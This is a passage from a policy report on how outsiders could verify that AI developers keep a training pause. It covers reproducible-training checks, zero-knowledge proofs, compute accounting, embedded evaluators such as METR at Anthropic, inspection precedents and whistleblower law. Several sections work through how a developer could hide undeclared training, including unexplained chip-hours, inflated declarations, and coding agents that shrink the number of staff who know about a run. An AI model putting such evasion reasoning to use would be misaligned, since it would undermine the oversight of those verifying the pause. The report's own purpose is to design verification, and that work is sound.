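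These differences can grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two training runs that differ only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models. The problem gets worse as developers use less precise numbers to save computing power. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a model over four chips instead of two, and 18 times as many of its predictions changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

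The verifier therefore needs the same kind of tolerance as when it recomputes answers. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that an auditor who repeats a chip's work on an ordinary processor may get a different result even if the chip calculated correctly. If training were exactly reproducible, the verifier could re-run a segment, hash the result and compare the 64-character hashes without any tolerance.

### Progress on reproducible training

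Developers already want exact reproducibility because it makes errors easier to find. According to *DASH* (2026), training that gives identical results on every run is increasingly standard in industry. This can reduce the throughput of the attention calculation, an important part of training, by up to 37.9%, though *DASH* recovers some of the loss by rearranging the work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 reproducible, so the method has been used beyond small experiments.

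Getting the same result twice on the same setup is the easiest case. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of only 2% for doing this with Nvidia's Megatron Core training software, but the results can change if the developer divides the work among the chips differently. A verifier with a smaller cluster, or with chips from another company, needs results that also match across different setups.

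Donaghy and colleagues went furthest in this direction. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s for about a month. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can re-run a step on a consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same bits. But training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary software. At that rate, the hypothetical five-week pretraining run would take at least six months.

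CertiSum adds much less overhead. It first checks whether the chip's fast calculation involved any rounding, and does the slower exact calculation only where it can't rule rounding out. Rhyner and colleagues used it to train a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips and got identical results on both. For the larger inputs they tested, it made training 12% to 61% slower than the same 4-bit training without it.

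Exact re-runs are also becoming possible for fine-tuning and RL. In ReplayAudit's tests, Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide includes a script for exactly repeatable RL on a model with half a billion weights, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents another system for repeatable RL. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, but *OVIG* (2026), published the same month, describes exact re-runs as difficult to deploy in training systems built for speed.

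Both views seem right. A developer could probably make its next run repeatable on its own chips with modest overhead, if it planned for this before starting. Making the run exactly repeatable for a foreign government with different chips would be much harder.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography could let a developer prove that it trained a model as described, without showing anyone the model. FlashProve does something similar for a model's individual answers. A proof of training must also cover calculating the corrections to the weights and applying them.

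*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the training examples, the corrections and the internal state of the training software from the verifier. The verifier sees hashes of the data and of the model before and after, and learns that the developer followed the agreed procedure and used only permitted data.

These proofs still take very long to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on one chip for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model. At that ratio, proving the hypothetical five-week run would take about 96 years.

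Baker and colleagues had estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000-fold. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a different design could reduce the burden on training to between 2% and 10%. The developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and training procedure before the run, and hashes of many intermediate results during it. The verifier then picks random steps and random numbers within them, and the developer proves that it calculated those numbers correctly. If at least 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, checking 4,605 of them will almost certainly find an error.

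The 2% to 10% overhead comes mostly from making the training repeatable and does not include producing the proofs. By the blueprint's estimates, proving one training step of a model with 405 billion weights would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so the verifier could challenge only a small fraction of the steps.

The design lets the developer commit beforehand to a maximum amount of compute, and the proofs include a running total. If the run went over the limit, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof. In principle, this could enforce the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per model in the clause drafted earlier, at least for models the developer had declared.

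But nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that they have not measured the target values, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates the corrections, with the same kind of arithmetic that chips use. Nobody has done this for a full language model, and the researchers' first goal is a model with just one million weights. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away, in mid-2029. The first version would not cover RL, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their weights on each token, as many frontier models do.

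Chips also make occasional silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of ten million chip-hours. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so the verifier would need a way to avoid accusing an honest developer.

### Training that nobody declared

All these methods can show that the training a developer declared happened as described, but a verifier checking a pause needs evidence that no undeclared training happened. For example, a perfect record of a small safety project in February would not show what the chips in the next building were doing.

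Training records help when the verifier combines them with compute accounting, in which every chip-hour needs an explanation. Scher and Thiergart include partial re-running of declared jobs among the ways to check a data center's records. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and pauses for 89 days, which gives it about 214 million chip-hours. Its account might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours | How the verifier checks a sample |
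|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 150 million | Re-run some of the answers |
| Declared training | 7 million | Re-run steps from sealed checkpoints |
| Evaluations | 20 million | Repeat some of the tests |
| Idle or under repair | 26 million | Compare with power meters |
| Unexplained | 11 million | No record to check |

The declared training took 7 million hours and amounts to 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the clause's limit for all training combined. The developer could have done another 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in the 11 million unexplained hours, for a total of more than twice the limit, even if the verifier confirmed every record. Better proofs of the declared hours wouldn't rule this out, so the verifier would have to account for more of the unexplained ones.

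A developer breaking a pause also has a reason to exaggerate its permitted training. If it declares 7 million chip-hours of safety work but does only half, it has 3.5 million chip-hours left for something else. Proof-of-learning is well suited to catching this, because it was designed to expose people who claim more training than they did. Choi and colleagues' memorization test can also estimate the largest share of the declared data that the developer might have skipped.

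The network taps in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design could help find undeclared work. The design includes them because a developer could otherwise prepare a consistent set of hashes for calculations its cluster never ran. The taps record traffic between servers, and if training is exactly repeatable, the verifier can work out what traffic each declared step should have produced. Traffic that no declared job explains would need investigating. The taps would miss work that stays inside a single server and any work on clusters without taps.

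Records can also make a secret model harder to use. The developer could agree that every model it releases in the year after the pause will have a training history that can be checked back to a hash published in February. It then couldn't release a secretly trained model, because that model's history would have a gap. But it could still use the secret model for its own research, or to write training data for an official model. The verifier would see that data in the transcript without knowing which model had written it.

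### Testing the model that customers use

Capability tests provide a check that doesn't depend on training records. A verifier can test the public model on 1 February and repeat the tests every few weeks through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer can't easily recognize the tester. A sudden improvement would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had trained the model, since better tools or longer reasoning can also raise scores.

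For tests inside the company, the verifier has to make sure it is testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation with Confidential Computing and checking that the code and weights match those in use. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer a cryptographic alternative. The auditor chooses a test text after the developer has committed to a checkpoint. The developer then proves the model's loss on that text without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the measured parts of the calculation took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This method needs far less computation than proving how the developer trained the model, because the amount doesn't depend on the length of the training.

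Such a proof could support a limit on perplexity like the one Pachocki suggested, or show that a new version had improved on the February checkpoint. It wouldn't expose a developer that had deliberately made the checkpoint's loss look worse before committing to it.

If scores on the public model stay the same, the verifier learns little. The model Anthropic delayed didn't exist yet when the company announced the delay, and OpenAI paused work on models it had not released. Either company could have broken its pause without changing anything customers could test.

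## What could resident inspectors and embedded evaluators confirm?

Someone working inside the developer could see what customers can't, such as unreleased models, canceled jobs and the schedule for the next run. Outsiders could do two different jobs there. A resident inspector works at a data center and watches the chips, cables and doors. An embedded evaluator works in the company's offices, reads plans, job schedules and messages, and talks to staff. This is what each could establish about a pause:

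| Question | Inspector at a data center | Evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the declared chips there? | Yes, by counting racks and checking serial numbers | Only on paper |
| Is a building switched off? | Yes | Only from records |
| Has a particular run stopped? | Can see chips go idle, but not which model they were training | Yes, from the scheduler, the checkpoints and the team in charge, if the records are genuine |
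| Is reinforcement learning continuing? | Hard to tell from serving customers | Yes, from task sets, graders and new checkpoints |
| Did the company change its plans? | No | Probably, from dated schedules and chip reservations |
| Is the company using undeclared chips? | Not if they are at another site | Perhaps, from contracts, budgets and invoices |

### Inspectors, cameras and seals

An inspector would start by checking the list of chips. At 20 minutes a rack, two inspectors could open a random sample of 59 racks, the number from the earlier sampling calculation, in a little over a day.

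To keep the count valid, the inspectors would put cameras on the doors and loading docks, and numbered seals that break when someone opens a cabinet or cable tray. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras and seals the same way to watch nuclear material between visits. Cameras would also show anyone adding a cable to get around a bandwidth limit. But a camera can't show what passes through an existing cable, and an engineer can start a training run without entering the building.

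Visits also have to be frequent, since a large cluster can reach the clause's per-model limit within hours. An inspector who lives nearby can walk in at any time with the scheduler's current list and use a power meter to check whether the racks listed as idle are idle. If 5% of those racks were actually running and the inspector checked 20 at random each day, the chance of missing all of the running racks would be 36% after one day and 5% after three. The check works only if nobody warns the people running a hidden job, since they could stop it for an hour.

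### What an evaluator could look for

Embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On the first day of a pause, an evaluator could find the frontier run in the scheduler, watch it stop and record the hash of its last checkpoint. Over the following weeks, the evaluator could check whether new checkpoints appeared and whether the team had moved to other work.

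Anthropic describes the evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's but doesn't specify what kind of employee. AI companies keep sensitive projects from much of their staff, so an evaluator with an average engineer's permissions might never come across a secret training run. A pause agreement should name the systems and records the evaluator can open, including the scheduler, checkpoint storage and chip contracts.

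Interviews can fill some gaps, but only if the evaluator talks to the right people. If 1% of a company's employees knew about a secret run, 15 interviews with randomly chosen employees would have a 14% chance of including at least one who knew. That person would still have to tell the truth, which is easier with protection against retaliation. The evaluator would do better to use the 15 interviews on engineers who keep the clusters running.

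### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. On 18 September, the company announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR.

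*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six-member METR team received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"; Boero, 2026) reports that the team can publish its conclusions on safety without an Anthropic veto. According to EconoTimes, however, Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings, so METR may be unable to publish all the reasons for its conclusions.

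The first large report from inside the company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October, so most of it came before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

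METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) summarized the result as "around twice as quickly", which is accurate but leaves out most of the uncertainty.

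METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version made this claim less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in that version. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

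None of this work verified a pause. It ended before Anthropic's delay began in November, and it measured how fast models were improving, a rate that can stay the same when a company postpones one training run.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether a finding depended heavily on redacted information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

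In its October announcement, Anthropic named "compute or training information" as examples of what it can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. A pause check would run into this problem because it would rely almost entirely on that information.

As part of its assessment, METR planned something close to such a check, an examination of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a harmless reason, but during a pause a verifier would have to treat a canceled compute check as a serious warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it allocates compute, and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. That monitoring, once it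 begins, will give outsiders some reason to believe the figures.

A disagreement about METR's findings shows why the missing numbers matter. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which

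progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵

so doubling the effective amount of research labor speeds up progress by a factor of 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46. Doubling the compute for experiments as well brings the factor to 2. To know how much of the speedup came from compute, one would need Anthropic's actual figures, and Tadepalli had to work from a model.

Redactions would do less damage to a report on a pause, however. METR's estimate of the acceleration depended on judgment, so readers needed the evidence to decide whether they agreed. "Did training exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between February and May?" has a short answer that reveals little to a competitor. An agreement could forbid the company to redact the answer, the dates, the share of chip-hours that the evaluators examined, and any request it refused or check it canceled. The exact amount of compute could stay secret. (A developer could also publish some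 of these figures itself.)

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should mainly produce and publish evidence. Publishing it also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. A pause with a numerical limit is precise enough to avoid her first objection. But she would probably still want more than a check whose records only METR sees, because nobody outside could tell whether METR did it well. A second team with the same access and a separate verdict would partly solve this.

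### Is METR a meaningful check?

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one, and each objection needs a separate answer.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it received free use of the company's models. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens. It depends more on the access than on the free use, and it acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect what companies let it see in the future. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period of close contact, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

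METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to the companies it evaluates. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. An evaluator that wanted to please its host would be unlikely to publish this criticism, although finding fault with a survey is easier than accusing a company of secretly training a model.

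METR also looks more independent than Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic itself says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, a nonprofit with outside donors, such as METR, is the better choice to verify a pause.

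Gyges has a stronger point about staff. Two and a half people can write a good report about a company in 11 weeks, but they couldn't follow every large job on its clusters. METR's other inspections have been even smaller. It lists two three-week tests of companies' internal monitoring. One METR employee did the Anthropic test, published in March, and another test, at OpenAI and published in October, was done by one METR employee and one person from Redwood Research. METR is growing, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But even with money, it takes time to find or train people who can read a frontier training schedule, and most people with that skill already work for AI companies.

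METR has little authority over Anthropic. It can't demand a document, question an engineer under oath or order a training run to stop. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR's only real power is to publish, subject to redaction. That would be enough if the public found out whenever METR left suddenly or Anthropic refused a request, because rivals could then draw their own conclusions.

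Even without legal powers, an evaluator can ask for answers in writing. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it followed up on the company's arguments and obtained further nonpublic evidence, some of it written. During a pause, an evaluator could ask a named executive to sign the sentence "we have told you about every cluster we can use." The evaluator might not be able to verify it, but if it were false, the executive would have told a specific lie, which would be harder to explain away later than a vague public statement.

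Evaluators create a security risk too. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An organization that holds several rivals' training schedules would be a much more attractive target, which gives companies a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators may take out of the building.

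### What the White House accord adds

Six AI companies promised outside scrutiny on 29 September, when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use.
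2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above.

The accord extends the idea of an outside evaluator from Anthropic to its main American competitors. This helps a pause because a developer is more likely to accept inspection if its rivals do too. The fourth layer also lets an evaluator report to someone other than the managers who might have approved a secret training run.

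The two-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its auditors would check whether a company's safety controls work, and a company could pass that check while training continuously. To verify a pause, the auditors would need a different assignment that included access to the company's compute records. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for paying them.

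### Nuclear plants, banks and missile factories

Governments have placed inspectors inside private companies and foreign factories for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and has long kept at least two at each operating site, with specialists visiting from regional offices. Federal rules give resident inspectors the same "immediate unfettered access" as regular employees and forbid plant staff to announce their arrival. Inspectors normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. If they find something dangerous, the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

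These powers didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. The US Government Accountability Office later found that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage but hadn't recognized how serious they were. The operator also admitted that employees had given the NRC false information. An evaluator at an AI company could make the same mistake by accepting that an unexplained group of checkpoints belonged to an old experiment.

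Amodei cites banking as the precedent. US supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest banks full-time, and the law lets examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Fees from the banks pay for much of this work, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Like Anthropic's evaluators, bank examiners keep most of what they see secret. The public accepts this partly because the examiners work for a government agency with legal powers.

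Even large teams of inspectors can miss problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by a unit in London, although roughly 100 examiners from two agencies worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept information about the trades from its main regulator, which had failed to notice when some routine reports left out the unit's results. A pause verifier should therefore keep a list of the records it expects each day and investigate as soon as one is missing. By contrast, before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

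Verifying a pause between rival states would be more like monitoring missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose first stage looked similar, and the factory at Votkinsk had assembled both. The Soviets allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the factory and watch its gate around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could check for banned missiles without seeing how the factory made anything, because they could measure any vehicle large enough to hold one and open a limited number of missile canisters each year.

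The arrangement lasted 13 years, and a later treaty continued the monitoring at Votkinsk until 2009. Inspectors arrived within weeks of the original treaty taking effect in June 1988, but their X-ray scanner for railcars wasn't ready until early 1990. In March 1990 the Soviets moved missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans scan them, because the two sides disagreed about how to use the machine. They resolved the dispute through negotiation. A three-month AI pause would leave no time for that, so the parties would have to test the equipment and agree on the rules beforehand.

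Votkinsk also had an advantage over a data center, because a missile has to leave through a gate. The hypothetical frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes, so someone could carry them out on a pocket-sized drive or send them over a network cable unseen. Gate monitoring would therefore work for racks of chips, which weigh more than a ton each, but not for model weights.

### How many people it would take

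Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,750 of them. Suppose a developer has five main sites. A light version would copy the nuclear plants, with two resident inspectors at each site, and one shared post to watch the cameras. A full version would have two inspectors on duty at each site at all times, plus three specialists in networks and chips:

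| Work | Light version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and specialists at five sites | 10 | 65 |
| Watching the cameras remotely | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluators inside the company | 6 | 12 |
| Sampling records and re-running work | 4 | 10 |
| Management, security and legal work | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 100 |

These are rough guesses, and they depend most on the number of sites. Each additional site adds two people to the light version and 13 to the full one. At $400,000 a person, including travel and equipment, the light version would cost about $11 million a year and the full version about $40 million. The sum is small next to the $135 million cost of leaving one building in Abilene idle for three months, and it is a tenth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend on evaluation in an average year.

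Recruiting the inspectors would be harder than paying them. METR had six people at Anthropic in October, as many as the light version needs inside the company, but nobody has announced inspectors for the data centers. Anthropic also rents much of its computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so those companies would have to admit the inspectors, possibly to halls that also hold other customers' equipment. If a foreign state insisted on its own team and staffed each of the five sites as the Americans staffed Votkinsk, it would need up to 150 people for the gates alone.

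## Would employees reveal a broken pause?

The people carrying out a training run would know about it even if the developer hid it from inspectors, and any of them could tell a verifier what power readings and chip records might not show. Whether anyone would do so depends largely on how many people know about the run and what they would risk by speaking.

### Who would know

A frontier run involves more people than the researchers who design it:

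| Job | What the person would notice | How the developer could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | The model's falling loss and new checkpoints | It couldn't, because it needs them |
| Cluster engineers | A job on thousands of chips that restarts after failures | Label the job as permitted work |
| Data engineers | Trillions of tokens prepared for training | Say that the data is for after the pause |
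| Finance staff | Chip bills and electricity costs | Point to minimum payments that it owes anyway |
| Security staff | A project with unusually tight access rules | Blame competitors and hackers |

In a fairly open company, a hundred or more people might learn about a run the size of the hypothetical one described earlier. If the developer restricted access to the run's files and told everyone else that the chips were serving customers, perhaps ten people would fully understand what was happening. Both numbers are guesses. New restrictions wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because AI companies already restrict access to sensitive projects to protect trade secrets.

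AI agents could further reduce the number of people needed to keep training in secret. If agents wrote the training code, watched the run overnight and restarted it after failures, two or three people might be enough. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Scher, who also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. A verifier could therefore ask for logs of everything the developer's coding agents did during the pause, although the developer would control them.

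### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 2% chance of reporting it during the pause, and each decides independently. With n people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 87% for 100 people, 18% for ten and 6% for three.

A lack of reports from employees is evidence that the developer is keeping the pause. A verifier that initially thinks there is a 20% chance of cheating and receives no reports should lower its estimate to about 3% if 100 people would have known, but only to 17% if ten would have.

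Employees of the same company don't decide independently, though. They have similar contracts, own the same shares and hear the same explanation from the same managers. If the company's lawyers tell the whole team that the run is allowed, everyone may believe it. Suppose that in half of all companies each informed person has a 4% chance of reporting, and in the other half nobody would ever report. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a report from 100 people falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more people could never raise it above 50%. Silence from 100 people would then lower the verifier's suspicion only to 11%.

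The developer also chooses who joins a secret project and can avoid anyone likely to object. Each person it chooses may assume that somebody else will speak up. Once one person has reported, others may be more willing to confirm the story, but that doesn't make the first report any more likely. That report may also come too late, because an employee who waits until after leaving the company might not expose a training run in February until the summer.

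### What it costs to speak

Employees of AI companies have taken large risks to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

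That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. This is discouraging for a verifier, because current employees are the most likely to know about a training run in progress.

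A more recent case is harder to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that her former colleagues know this.

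None of these people exposed a secret training run. Doing so would probably require revealing more confidential information than they did, such as the name of an unreleased model or the number of chips it was using. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage even reports to Congress. A clause that no court would enforce can also discourage reports, since an employee would need a lawyer to find out that it is unenforceable.

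Equity discourages reporting even when no contract forbids it. If news of a broken pause cut the company's value by 10%, an employee with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000, and colleagues with shares would lose money too. A pause agreement can't easily remove that loss, but the developer could use it to waive confidentiality for anyone, including contractors, who tells the verifier about training during the pause.

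### Does the law protect a report about a pause?

California's SB 53, the transparency law described earlier, protects employees who report certain dangers and violations. It doesn't mention voluntary pauses, so the employee would have to connect the broken pause to something that the law covers. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) offers three possible ways to do that:

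- **The developer broke its own rules.** A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A pause that the framework requires is therefore binding. OpenAI's commitment to pause at the "Critical" level is in its framework, but Anthropic announced its delay in an essay.
- **The developer lied.** The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Announcing a safety pause while continuing to train could count, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.
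- **The run is dangerous.** It would have to create a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A secret run might break a pause without coming close to that.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that any employee can report the first two. Only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents can rely on the third, and it's unclear how many people that includes. The law doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that some used more. If so, the law probably covers Anthropic too.

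The first route has a gap because a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It might drop a promised pause on the first day and tell the public a month later. OpenAI's August halt lasted two weeks, about half the time allowed for publication.

SB 53 also protects only certain reports, mainly those to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on them. An employee who went to METR or a newspaper would need some other protection. The attorney general can pass a report on to other parts of government, but employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, so a rival company might never hear about a genuine report.

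If the developer retaliates, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This protects the employee strongly in court, but the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too low to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages.

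The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of AI Act violations. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, which California's law doesn't, although spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Breaking a voluntary pause doesn't itself violate the AI Act, but a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model for the European market will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. An employee could perhaps report a secret run of that size as a failure to notify. The directive would probably help an employee in Dublin more than one in San Francisco.

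The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The leading proposal, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover current and former employees and contractors. Someone who lost a job for reporting could get it back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill protects reports of any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. That description would fit a developer that paused because of a dangerous incident, as OpenAI did in August, and secretly resumed before fixing the problem. It would fit Anthropic's delay less well, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

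The AI Whistleblower Protection Act made no progress between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense act, which senators also wanted to use to pass the Chip Security Act. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) finds that the whistleblower bill already meets most of what a strong law requires, but suggests changes, including to its penalties and reporting channels. State protections could shrink. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether that would affect SB 53's whistleblower rules depends on the final wording.

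Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect its employees. The Act covers staff of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. If Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a training run and then trained the model anyway, that might count as securities fraud. Scher notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

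### Asking staff to sign

Whistleblowers have to come forward on their own. A verifier can instead ask chosen employees to sign a regular statement that no forbidden run has taken place. Each then has to tell the truth, lie in writing or refuse. Scher suggests at least five signatories from different divisions. An engineer who runs the developer's clusters could sign something like this every two weeks:

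> From 1 to 14 February 2027, I could see every job on the clusters listed in Annex A. I know of no training that exceeded the limits in the pause agreement, and no cluster missing from the list. Nobody has asked me to leave anything out. I am sending this statement directly to the Verifier.

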